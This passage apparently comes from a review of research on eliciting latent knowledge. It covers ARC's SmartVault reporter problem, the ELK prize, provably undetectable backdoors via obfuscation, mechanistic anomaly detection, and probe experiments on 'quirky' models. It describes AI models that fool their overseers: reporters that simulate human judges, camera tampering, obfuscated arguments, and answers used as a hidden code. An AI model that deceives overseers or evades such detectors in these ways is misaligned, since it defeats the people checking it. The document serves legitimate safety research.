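A probe trained on the first three kinds of argument could have learned to answer either question, because the answers differ only for the 1,024-step argument. Whichever it learned, it would do equally well on new arguments of those three kinds, so a high AUROC on them would not show which question it was answering. If the evaluator labels the 1,024-step argument anyway, the label will be "not flawed", and training on it will favour the human simulator.

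The long solution's label comes from ground truth and not from the evaluator's unaided opinion. Such labels may not settle the matter, but Christiano and colleagues agree that they help. They consider a version of the vault in which a trusted person operates the machinery, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then supplies the labels. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, and a watcher who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this watcher gives the wrong answer, and training corrects it.

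Training may only turn it into a better human simulator, which behaves like a watcher who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter matches every label the operator can supply, but it fails when a stronger system exploits a weakness that no human has listed, such as a physical effect in transistors that people do not understand. A set of arguments with errors planted by experts would have the same gap, because a reporter could learn to recognize every kind of error that people know how to plant and still miss one that only a model would make.

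### Why perfect debate would not be enough

Debate is meant to help the evaluator find flaws, so that people can label some arguments they otherwise couldn't. Christiano worked on the obstacles to debate, including obfuscated arguments, before turning to this problem. He and his colleagues assume for the sake of argument that all those obstacles have been overcome and that AI assistants honestly tell people whatever they can discover and explain. They still expect the human simulator to persist, for two reasons.

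One reason is the amount of computation required. The predictor learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors, while people learn from explanations, experiments and arguments, even when AI speeds these up. There is no particular reason to expect the two processes to reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues compare a network that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. Training the network that explains could take far more computation.

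They want a method that adds little to the cost of training the original system, since developers under competitive pressure might not use an expensive one. That budget limits how much the assistants can teach the evaluator. The human simulator can then simulate an evaluator who has had all the help the budget allows. It answers correctly when that evaluator could understand what is happening and wrongly otherwise. Barnes and Christiano describe a similar limit when they distinguish between knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning, which debate can check, and knowledge that comes from generalizing over data. For the second kind, they write, people may have to trust what the model has learned without checking each case.

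This part of the argument is plausible but unproven. Christiano and colleagues accept that someone might show that groups of people can learn anything gradient descent can, about as efficiently, and that this would defeat their counterexample.

The other reason is that the model's concepts may not match ours. A proposal called imitative generalization comes close to having people skip the explanations and adopt the model's view of the world directly. It searches for the change to people's beliefs that would most improve their predictions. The best change might remove the concepts "diamond" and "robber". Someone who adopted it could predict the video very well and still not know whether the diamond was in the room.

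Christiano and colleagues imagine that our universe is a simulation and that the aliens running it give us its code. Working out the simulation's rules through ordinary science might take tens of thousands of years. Finding which parts of the code correspond to people and tables might take only a few years, because the right match could be obvious once somebody found it. But they cannot say how to recognize the right match for an arbitrary model, and without such a test a search might again produce the human simulator. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, identifies this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

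They doubt the mismatch will be as neat as it would be in a model that represents only atoms. They worry more about networks whose workings are partly recognizable and partly too complicated for any short explanation. For arguments, this would mean that the model has nothing corresponding to "this step is wrong". Instead, it might have thousands of weak associations that together lead it to predict that a bridge built on this calculation will fall down. A probe for "wrong step" would have to combine those associations into the concept, and labels from simple cases might not determine how.

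### Penalties meant to favour the direct translator

If the answers cannot separate the two reporters, training has to favour one for the way it works inside. The usual method adds a penalty to the loss:

total loss = answer loss + λ × penalty

Here λ is a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty. Both reporters have an answer loss of zero on the training data, so the one with the lower penalty has the lower total loss. Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty that is always lower for the direct translator, and for each candidate they try to describe a situation where it is not.

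**Complexity.** A penalty on size favors a direct translator over a human simulator only if the predictor is simple enough. The translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's variables and ours, while the simulator has to contain a description of how people reason about everything relevant. If the simulator takes a million parameters and the dictionary 10,000, the penalty selects the translator. But the dictionary grows with the predictor, while the simulator's size depends only on people. If a more detailed predictor needs a dictionary of ten million parameters, the same penalty selects the simulator.

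One worked example of this uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. The people in the example see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they think in terms of objects that move or flicker. A direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells for each object, so its size grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. A simulator stores only how people expect the objects to behave, so it grows more slowly and becomes the simpler reporter once the objects are large enough.

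**Computation time.** Penalizing slow reporters should favor direct translation, because simulating a person's whole line of thought ought to take longer than looking up one fact. The size of the predictor can again reverse this, since in a predictor with 10¹³ variables even a simple answer might require reading a great many of them. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less convincing than the one about complexity, because the predictor has already done the hard reasoning and a direct translator can reuse the results. The penalty might work if the training questions were hard for a simulated person to reason about but had answers that were easy to look up. Questions that are too hard, such as ones about an encrypted message, wouldn't help because neither reporter could answer them. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether anyone can build a suitable set of questions.

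**Dependence on late variables.** The predictor computes the final video last, so a reporter that needs that video to say what happened is suspicious. This penalty penalizes a reporter for all the computation behind each hidden state it reads. Suppose a thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves, and later the picture tears. A direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft, but a human simulator has to wait until the predictor has also inferred the tear, because the tear determines what people will believe.

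A careful thief might also tamper with the camera first, and take the diamond only if nobody could ever find out. When the camera fails, a theft is still uncertain, but people are already certain not to notice one. A reporter can then save computation by stopping as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think it is. The same could easily happen with arguments. A model might predict from a draft's length and subject that the evaluator will find nothing wrong, long before it has worked out whether the conclusion is true.

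**Working with many predictors.** A direct translator interprets the internals of one particular predictor, so it would produce nonsense if attached to another. A human simulator needs only the video, so it would work with almost any predictor. Training could therefore penalize reporters that work with too many predictors. A human simulator can avoid this penalty by checking whether it is attached to the expected predictor and giving absurd answers if it is not. This check is easy when the predictor is easy to describe, as a physics simulation might be even if it tracked an enormous number of atoms.

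**Inconsistency across inputs.** A human simulator produces a plausible story for each video separately, and the stories may not fit together. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him, which has a 1% chance of happening. The predictor has learned that the camera can be corrupted when a program reads the same place in memory over and over, so it gives corruption a 49% chance in these cases. People who do not know about the effect give it 1%. The diamond will look safe if either the vault works or the camera is corrupted, so the predictor's estimate that it will look safe is about 50%, while theirs is about 2%.

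The direct translator reports a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the diamond is safe. It reports a 0.49 × 0.01, or about 0.5%, chance of both, as expected for independent events. The human simulator starts from the video, in which the diamond looks safe half the time. A person would consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations, so the simulator splits the 50% equally and reports about 25% for each. It almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain the video. If the events were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time. A reported rate far below that suggests that the reporter is explaining the video rather than reading the predictor's own model.

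To avoid detection, a bad reporter would have to find such patterns and adjust its answers to hide them. That seems to require running the predictor many times to learn where people's expectations are wrong. Christiano and colleagues suggest a shortcut: if the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human's model, an intermediate model only twice the size of the human's could find many of the same errors with a tiny fraction of the computation. They also suspect that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise checking for consistency would be enough to establish the truth. They admit that this argument is far from conclusive, and that some consistency check might give the direct translator a large advantage.

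None of the penalties ruled out the bad reporter in every case, but it needed increasingly special circumstances to get past them. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at about 50%. He and his colleagues were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent, although they could not define a "reason". A related idea, mechanistic anomaly detection, would check whether an output looks good for the right reasons, but the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes it as mostly set aside for now.

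### The 2022 prize

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals in January and February 2022. *ELK prize results* reports 197 entries. Of these, 32 won between $5,000 and $20,000 and 24 received honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. To win, a proposal had to overcome the counterexamples ARC had already listed, but the judges then found a new counterexample for each main group of winners. Most entries explored approaches ARC had considered before.

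Sam Marks proposed that a reporter's answers should change only a little when the world changes a little. Suppose a thief takes one second to put a screen in front of the camera, then half a second on the next attempt, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives much the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". However, it is hard to measure how small a change is. If the predictor stores its picture of the world as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the hidden state but greatly changes the world it describes. The text of an argument has the same problem, since changing one word can turn a sound proof into a false one.

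Another group of entries rewarded the reporter for giving answers that help a second AI with some task, such as reconstructing the predictor's hidden states, because honest answers seem especially informative. But on questions people have no way to answer, the reporter can use its answers as a code, choosing whichever one carries the most information to the second AI. Rules about phrasing and consistency make this harder, but some questions will always leave room for it, such as the Alignment Research Center's example of what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Whether somebody has tampered with the camera can be another such question, and then the reporter would be using the answer people need as part of its code.

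Other entrants proposed starting with a simple predictor, for which direct translation may be the easiest way to answer. They would then enlarge the predictor gradually, allowing only small changes to the reporter at each stage. Many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest because small updates preserve honesty. The counterexample is a predictor that develops a second, quite different way of predicting alongside the first. A direct translator would need to learn an entirely new translation for the second way, while a human simulator could handle it immediately. The reporter might then be honest about only some of the model's knowledge.

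One suggestion that did not win a prize resembles how people might try to train a detector of flawed arguments. Developers would collect verdicts from evaluators given more and more time and help, perhaps an hour, a day and a month, and hope that the reporter would extrapolate to the truth. But the reporter could instead extrapolate to what an evaluator would say after a year, which would be an improvement but would still miss flaws that take longer to find.

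Several entrants wanted to detect the human simulator by its resemblance to a model that predicts people's behaviour. The judges replied that a reporter could contain a scrambled version of the same reasoning, so looking inside it would not reveal whether it was a human simulator or a direct translator. The scrambling would add some size and computation, but if simulation needs much less of both than direct translation, the scrambled simulator would still need less.

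### What counts as knowing

Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge. They limit themselves to "narrow elicitation", which covers plain questions about the world, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The answer must be unambiguous to anyone who understands what happened. A proposal fails only if its reporter gives a clearly wrong answer when the model knows the right one.

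Christiano and colleagues give several signs that a model knows better: it understands the question well enough to predict how people use the words in it, the fact in question has effects that people roughly understand, some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks that fact, and this tracking improves the model's performance. They don't claim that all of these are necessary, but a counterexample that clearly has them all is strong evidence against a proposal.

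Knowledge that a conclusion is false can meet this standard. The iceberg debates were about what happens to the water level, which anyone can observe, so a model that predicts such scenes well has to track the answer. But if the model has not located the flaw, the question "Is step 613 wrong?" does not meet the standard, because nothing in the model tracks the answer.

Whether narrow elicitation can reveal an undemonstrable flaw depends on what the failing step is about. Few legislators could follow the legal reasoning behind the exemption in the tax bill, but they can understand whether the company will pay, so narrow elicitation covers that question. Some flaws may involve only concepts the evaluator lacks. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that attributes influenza to viruses, while the people questioning it blame miasma, or bad air. The researchers do not require the AI to explain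 viruses, so even a complete solution to their problem could leave a flaw of this kind hidden, unless it affected an outcome the evaluator knew to ask about.

The requirement about performance rules out an error signal without belief. It also creates a difficulty for debate that the SmartVault does not have. The vault's predictor has to match the real video, so tracking what happens reduces its loss. A debater's reward depends only on winning, so if nobody can ever expose a flaw, training on debates does not reward the debater for working out whether the conclusion is true. Any such knowledge has to come from its other training, which may not cover the conclusion in dispute.

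### Do the counterexamples describe real networks?

One objection is that trained networks do not reason with neat Bayes nets. A counterexample shows only that a bad reporter is possible in some imaginable network, and training may not produce one in practice. Developers can also reply that they need a method that works on the models they have.

Christiano and colleagues accept that real models are messier and probably mix many ways of reasoning, but they think it likely that some of that reasoning resembles inference in a Bayes net. They would also find it strange if a method worked on a messy model but failed on a tidy one, which should be easier to translate. They allow that messiness could change the size at which a method fails. As a caricature, a method that fails on tidy models above a billion parameters might work on real ones up to a trillion. They study the worst case mainly because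 a method that relies on AI being unable to outsmart people could fail soon after AI reaches human level, leaving little time to find another.

This is a good reason to look for methods that cover the worst case, but it does not show how common the worst case is. Most of the counterexamples depend on direct translation being harder than simulating a person, which may not be true for many facts in current models. Christiano and colleagues say that if a single neuron represents whether the diamond is in the room, either interpretability or a trained reporter should find it fairly easily. Researchers would still have to check that the neuron does not represent "a human thinks the diamond is in the room", perhaps by looking at how it relates to other neurons. In the hard cases, the translation is more complicated than the predictor itself, and the structure researchers were looking for could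 come from the reporter rather than the predictor.

The easier case has some experimental support. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen and Belrose, 2023) found that simple probes could recover correct answers from models trained to give wrong ones, even on problems harder than the ones used to train the probes. Mallen and Belrose could confirm this because they had the correct answers to the harder problems, but nobody has a correct answer for the 1,024-step argument.

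Christiano and colleagues also say that if they had to supervise a powerful model at short notice, they would train many reporters, with different penalties and different data, and distrust an action if any one of them reported tampering. They expect a reporter that fails to usually do so by agreeing with the human, so even a single report of tampering deserves attention. This still requires at least one reporter to be close enough to a direct translator to detect the problem. The rule would also cause many false alarms if applied to arguments. If twenty reporters each wrongly flag 5% of sound arguments, and their mistakes are independent, together they will flag 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of sound arguments.

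## Theory: when a network's internals are as hard to check as an argument

Anyone who runs a model can record every number it computes, whereas a judge has only a debater's words. Even with that record, a researcher may find the computation as hard to follow as a judge finds an obfuscated argument.

The problem could return in two forms. When a model rejects a conclusion, it may do so for a *distributed reason*, the combined effect of thousands of small influences. A researcher could check any one of them, but a full account would be a long chain of claims, and a mistake in it could be as hard to find as the false step among 1,024. In the tax bill, a distributed reason would be an exemption that follows from four hundred small definitions, none of which matters much alone. Alternatively, the model may contain an *obfuscated computation*, which nobody could feasibly work out even if they could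 see every number in it. In the tax bill, this would be a schedule written in a cipher whose key the drafter has destroyed.

### How long an account of a tiny network gets

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) gives an idea of how quickly such accounts grow. It is a collection of very small networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC counts a network as explained when someone can calculate its accuracy from its parameters without running it on examples.

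For a 10-parameter network whose inputs are lists of two numbers, the researchers divided the possible inputs into six regions. In each region the output follows one simple formula, so they could check the formulas one by one. They predicted an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

The number of regions grows exponentially with a network's depth, so checking every region soon becomes impossible. The researchers used approximate symmetries to save work on a network with 32 parameters, which they think they more or less understand. The next one they studied closely has 432 parameters and handles lists of ten. They worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do. One, for example, holds roughly the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Most of the other 11 have too many connections to separate in this way, and the errors in the approximations grow as the neurons get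 more complex. ARC could describe part of the mechanism but could not derive the network's 95.3% accuracy from it. A commenter has since said their own tool can do this, but has not made it public.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

An obfuscated computation is a different problem, because even a very patient reader would fail. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, examine when this can happen by studying backdoors. A backdoor is a change that makes a function give a different output on one particular input, the trigger, while it behaves the same almost everywhere else. A model that argued honestly except on a few rare occasions would be similar. The researchers define a game:

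1. The attacker chooses how likely each input is and picks an original function f, with outputs 0 and 1, from a known class of functions.
2. Chance selects a trigger x\*.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f at x\*, but on no more than a small share ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input, or f\* with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description, can draw random examples of its behaviour, and has to say which case it is.

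A class is *defendable* if some method lets the defender win almost every time, even against an attacker who knows the method. The attacker must commit to f before seeing the trigger, because otherwise defence could be impossible. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on the rest. An attacker who knew the trigger could choose an f that outputs 1 on the trigger and an f\* that outputs 1 on another random input. Either way, the defender would receive a function with one special input, together with an unrelated input to test, and could only guess.

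How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. Rules of the form "1 above some cut-off" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule gives 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time fails with a probability proportional to the VC dimension times ε, up to a maximum of one-half, which is the failure rate from guessing.

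Their defence works by relearning the function. The defender draws a sample of examples, learns a new function from them, and applies it to the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if the majority prediction differs from the output of the function it received. The samples have to be small enough that most of them miss the inputs the attacker changed. With a VC dimension of 100 and a backdoor that changes one input in a million, samples of about 200,000 examples would be small enough, and the proof then limits the failure rate to about 0.15%.

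In general this defence takes exponential time, because the learning step does. It becomes feasible for classes that are efficiently *PAC learnable* ("probably approximately correct"), meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, learn an approximately correct function from random examples. Polynomial time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and is the standard theoretical meaning of "feasible".

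### Defending by looking at the mechanism

Decision trees can be defended without learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no questions to an input and gives the answer at the leaf the input reaches. If all inputs are equally likely, only about one in a million reaches a given leaf 20 questions deep. Suppose the attacker may change the tree's answer on at most one input in 2⁴⁰, roughly a trillion. The original and backdoored trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves as the trigger, so the depths of those two leaves must add up to at least 40. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about 0.1% of inputs reach a leaf of depth 20 or more. The trigger's leaf in the original tree is therefore almost certainly shallower than 20, which makes its leaf in the backdoored tree deeper than 20. The defender can reject any input that reaches a leaf deeper than 20.

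Christiano, Hilton and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reached its output and needs no other examples. They hoped a similar defence would work for logical formulas by flagging an input if any part of the formula received an unusual combination of values. Thomas Read found a counterexample. He took the formula "the last two inputs are both 1" and wrote a backdoored version whose output differs on a single input. On random inputs, every part of the backdoored formula receives each possible combination at least one time in eight, so nothing looks unusual on the trigger input, just as no step looks doubtful in the 1,024-step argument. However, rewriting Read's formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is almost never active.

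### A backdoor that no feasible method can detect

Rewriting can also hide a backdoor. An *indistinguishability obfuscator* is a program that scrambles a circuit, a network of logic gates, without changing what it computes. If two circuits of the same size give the same output on every input, no feasible computation can determine which of them a scrambled version came from. Cryptographers have built such obfuscators under well-studied assumptions about which problems are hard.

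Polynomial-size circuits, whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, can carry out any feasible calculation, including running a neural network. They are not efficiently defendable if obfuscators exist and some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

In the proof, the attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to turn each input into a 0 or 1. To anyone without the key, the outputs look like coin tosses. The attacker scrambles a circuit for this function to get the original function f. After the trigger is picked at random, the attacker replaces the key with a "punctured" one that works on every input except the trigger, adds the wrong output for the trigger, and scrambles the new circuit to get f\*.

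To see why the defender cannot tell f from f\*, imagine a third circuit that has the punctured key but the right output at the trigger. It behaves exactly like f, so the defender can't distinguish the two once both are scrambled. It differs from f\* only in one hard-coded bit. Without the full key, that bit looks random, so the defender cannot tell whether it is correct. Any polynomial-time method for telling f from f\* therefore does barely better than guessing.

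A defender with unlimited time would still win. The VC dimension of these circuits is at most the number of bits needed to describe one. For long inputs, that is tiny compared with the number of possible inputs, and the attacker changed the circuit's output on only one of them. The circuit's description contains enough information to detect the backdoor, but extracting it takes too much computation.

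### What the theorem leaves open about trained networks

The theorem only rules out a method that works on every circuit, so a method might still work on the networks developers train. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their cryptographic construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in a looser sense, and training against a detector's reading might encourage this.

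The game also differs from training in how the hidden behaviour arises. The attacker's method has to work for a random trigger, but a trained model's rare behaviour comes from its architecture and data, with no such restriction. This difference also weakens the reassuring results, because a defence that relearns the function may fail against behaviour that a similar learning process produced. The researchers expect mechanistic defences to carry over better, but have few examples of them.

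Developers have an important advantage over the defender in the game because they can watch the network being built. In the cryptographic construction, anyone with the original key could calculate the right output at the trigger and see that the circuit's output is wrong. A record of training might similarly reveal what can't be found from the finished weights alone.

### Flagging an abnormal reason

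When a network's reasons are distributed across its internals, ARC wants to let an algorithm use an explanation of the network that no person could follow. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes how this would work in the SmartVault. An algorithm starts with videos in which the diamond looks safe and nobody has tampered with anything. It finds an explanation of how the predictor produces that picture, for instance that light keeps reflecting off an unchanging arrangement of atoms. When a new video also shows a safe diamond, the algorithm tests whether the same explanation covers it.

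If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture still stays the same, but now the reason is that the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The explanation no longer applies, so the algorithm raises an alarm without needing to recognize a robber or a fake. Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for strange inputs, this method looks for inputs that the network handles strangely, even if the inputs are ordinary.

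ARC's example is about cameras, but the same idea could apply to arguments. The algorithm would learn how a model produces persuasive arguments when they are sound, and flag any argument that is persuasive for a different reason, such as a search for claims that neither side can settle. This would suit flaws that no one can locate, because the algorithm could flag an argument without identifying the false step. But it works only if sound arguments are persuasive for a normal reason that flawed ones don't share. A model trained to win debates might write all its arguments, sound or not, because it predicts that the judge will accept them. An obfuscated argument would then succeed for the normal reason, and the algorithm would not flag it.

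In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose trained detectors on models' internal features to flag cases that differ substantially from the training environment. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They concluded that the methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses but not yet for high-stakes ones.

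The theory is also undeveloped. In a 2026 account of the research plan, an Alignment Research Center researcher wrote that nobody had turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and that he could not begin to say how it would work.

### Explanations that only an algorithm reads

ARC has focused instead on the explanations themselves. A *heuristic explanation* uses a network's structure to support a numerical estimate of its behaviour. It need not be a proof, and it typically treats quantities as unrelated unless there is a reason to connect them.

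ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a network's output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of catastrophe is about 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this from the network's outputs alone would take around 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million in total. Explanations of real networks would be far more complicated. ARC expects they could be as large as the network and just as unreadable, so a second algorithm, the estimator, would use them to calculate the answer.

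Since no person will check the explanation line by line, ARC needs another test of its quality. The *matching sampling principle* conjectures that, with a suitable explanation, an estimator can do at least as well as running the network on random inputs for the same computing time. In the time that 1/ε² runs would take, the estimate must satisfy

average squared error ≤ ε² × V

where V is the variance of the network's output and the average is over many questions about the network. With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator has the time of 10,000 runs and must be as accurate as an average of 10,000 outputs.

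The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must not assume that the network behaves on untested inputs as it does on tested ones. Suppose a rough analysis suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on a hundred test inputs. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would adjust only for those hundred inputs, out of perhaps 2¹⁰⁰, so its estimate would stay close to 0 unless something in the network's structure justified changing it. This rule is meant for models that might behave well on every input anyone tests but badly on others.

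ARC has achieved this for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate how averages, correlations and higher-order statistics change from layer to layer in networks with random weights. They prove that, for a fixed depth and certain activation functions, their method is faster than sampling at high precision by a factor equal to the network's width. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling over a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage grew for rarer events. But random networks need no explanation, because training has put no structure into them. As of 2025, ARC had made only partial progress on networks with a single trained layer.

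For trained networks, ARC wants to build the explanation during training, because obfuscation could make the finished weights impossible to analyse. It hopes this would take about as much computation as the training itself, doubling the total. The estimator would not always be able to verify the explanation. For example, if training tried many random settings and kept one with an extremely high average output, an algorithm that tracked training could report this but might have no short proof of it. The estimator would then have to accept the report. ARC considers this acceptable and estimates that requiring verification would multiply the running time by the size of the network.

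A judge who hears about a flaw that no one can demonstrate must similarly either trust the claim or run a check that takes more resources than the judge has. But the debater's reward depends on persuading the judge, while developers can choose to reward the explanation only for accurate estimates.

### Can anyone find such explanations?

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as its director that year, describes the plan as two bets. The first is that every behaviour of a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, to which he gives less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a significant chance of knowing within 6 to 12 months.

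A former ARC researcher, who left in January 2025, puts the chance close to zero. He argued that some of what a network does has no explanation inside it. For example, a model follows "Barack" with "Obama" simply because its training text did. An explanation has to accept such facts without further analysis, but if it also accepts "the model behaves well when asked" as a plain fact, it explains nothing that matters for safety. ARC replied in 2026 that an explanation may leave only facts about the outside data unexplained, and must derive everything the network computes from them. Simpler facts are preferable, and "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. This position is clearer than ARC's earlier one, but ARC has not yet tested it on a network trained on real data.

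The same critic expects mechanistic anomaly detection to raise too many false alarms. If the AI guarding a vault protects the diamond in a way that never occurred in training, the diamond is safe for a new reason, and the detector may report a theft. One of his former colleagues agreed that this was among the most serious objections. If the same problem arises with arguments, a sound proof that uses an original method might look as suspicious as an obfuscated one.

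Another critic doubted that assumptions about independence are the right basis for explaining networks, and compared the plan to building all of physics on one favourite kind of model. A third objected, in the discussion of Christiano's post, that whether a model serves people's intentions depends on the people and the situation as well as the weights. That objection matters less here, because whether a bridge will stand or a tax will raise money does not depend on anyone's intentions.

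Christiano's own replies in that discussion show a more serious limit for known but unverifiable flaws. The estimator would give a lower chance of winning in games where a model was not trying to play chess well, but it would never report that the model "is not trying". To detect an attempt to seize power, one could estimate the chance that something would look badly wrong if people investigated. Christiano acknowledges that this fails if the model acts so that even an investigation would find nothing, and that one would then have to ask about the causes of what people observe.

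An obfuscated argument is that kind of case. If the estimator is asked whether a judge would find a mistake among the 1,024 steps, "probably not" is a perfectly accurate estimate, but it answers the human simulator's question. The estimator could do better if someone could define the outcome without referring to a judge, such as whether the bridge will stand, but such a precise definition is often missing.

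### Unreadable arguments and unreadable internals

| | Obfuscated argument | Distributed reason | Obfuscated computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows what | The author knows that the conclusion is false but not which step fails | The model represents the verdict, but nobody has an account of how it arises | The attacker knows the trigger and the defender does not |
| What is hidden | The false step, from everyone | No single fact, only the pattern that many small effects make together | The trigger, from anyone without the key |
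| What checking costs | 512 of 1,024 steps for an even chance, doubling with each level | Exponential in depth if done case by case; about the cost of training if ARC's plan works | More than any polynomial-time method can afford |

A distributed reason is the kind of reason most like an obfuscated argument, because in both a reader can approve every small claim and still be wrong about the whole. But a researcher can test an account of a network by comparing its predictions with what the network does. If the account implies 95% accuracy and the network gets 70% of known problems right, the account is missing something. The judges of the iceberg debates had no similar way to test an argument. This advantage shrinks when nobody knows the right answers, because the researcher can still predict the network's outputs but can't measure how often they are right.

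An obfuscated computation, such as a backdoored circuit, contains evidence of the backdoor that a defender with more time or the original key could use. An obfuscated argument has a flaw that even its author never located. Watching training might therefore help against obfuscated computations, but it would not locate a flaw that the model never located.

Even if a network's reasons for classifying a conclusion as false are distributed or obfuscated, it could still store that classification as a simple pattern in its hidden states. A linear probe could then find the classification without recovering the reasons. Researchers would need experiments to learn how often this happens, starting with models whose answers they already know to be false.

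## Controlled experiments: probing models whose answers are known to be false

An experimenter can test whether a probe recovers hidden knowledge by making a model give false answers to questions whose true answers are known. The experimenter needs some reason to think the model could have answered correctly, since otherwise there would be no hidden knowledge to recover. The probe is trained on cases where the model answers truthfully, then applied to cases where it does not. If the probe tracks the truth, it will still agree with the true answers, but if it only predicts the model's output, it will switch to the false ones.

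### Alice and Bob

Mallen and Belrose built their "quirky" language models for this purpose in 2023. They started with eight existing models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, and made 96 quirky models by training a copy of each a little further on each of twelve sets of yes-or-no questions. Training favoured the right answer when the name Alice appeared in a question, and the answer that follows from one particular mistake when the name was Bob.

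In the addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Given 30 + 45 = 75, the model should answer "true" for Alice and "false" for Bob, and given 30 + 45 = 85, it should do the opposite. In another set, Bob calls a product review positive if it contains any of 2,000 approving words, even if the review is a complaint. Bob's answers are not simply Alice's reversed, so he is sometimes right by accident.

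We can't tell from Alice's questions alone whether a probe has learned to detect that a statement is true or that the speaker will call it true, because for Alice these always agree. Bob's questions let us distinguish the two. This ambiguity is much like the one between a direct translator and a human simulator.

In the most demanding test, Mallen and Belrose trained a probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. Depending on the subject, the easy questions had small numbers, large cities or well-known books, or were ones that other models answered well. The researchers scored each probe by how much of the gap between Bob and Alice it closed:

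(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

All three quantities are AUROCs for telling true statements from false ones. On hard questions, Bob's answers score 0.53, which is the floor, and Alice's score 0.87, which is the ceiling. The best probe reached 0.79, or 75% of the way from floor to ceiling. When the training and test questions covered the full range of difficulty, the best probe got 89% of the way.

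That probe read the model's hidden states on a contrast pair for each question, which is two copies of the text, one with "true" added as the answer and one with "false". A plain probe, which read only the end of the question, closed 68% of the gap in the demanding test. The best probe closed 92% of the gap for the sentiment of reviews but only 40% for science questions.

The choice of layer mattered too. Early layers carried little information of any kind. In the middle layers, probes trained on Alice kept giving the true answer when Bob was speaking, but in later layers they sometimes switched to Bob's answer. The last layer still contained the truth, since a probe trained there with true labels for Bob's questions reached an AUROC of about 0.86, almost the same as for Alice's. A late probe trained on Alice can therefore miss truth that is present, because more than one pattern fits her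 answers and training may pick the wrong one.

In practice nobody would have true labels for Bob, so Mallen and Belrose chose the layer using only Alice's questions. They took the earliest layer whose advantage over guessing was at least 95% of the best layer's. If the best layer had an AUROC of 0.90, for example, they would use the first layer to reach 0.88.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, training probes to predict Bob's answers and applying them to Alice's questions. These probes tended to keep predicting Bob's answers, even though the model was now answering as Alice. The hidden states thus contained at least two readable answers at once, and the training labels determined which one a probe found.

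### How close Bob is to a dishonest debater

These experiments are encouraging for one part of the problem. If a model argues for a conclusion that it represents as false, a probe may be able to detect that, even on questions harder than any the probe was trained on. A judge would need this information when no one has located the flaw in the argument.

However, each quirky model was trained to give right answers when the prompt named Alice, on the same kinds of question that it was trained to get wrong when the prompt named Bob. A debater trained only to win gets no such training in giving right answers. Mallen and Belrose acknowledge a worse possibility that they did not test, in which a model always uses some process that does not track the truth but happens to agree with it wherever people can check. A probe trained on the checkable cases could then learn that process instead of the truth.

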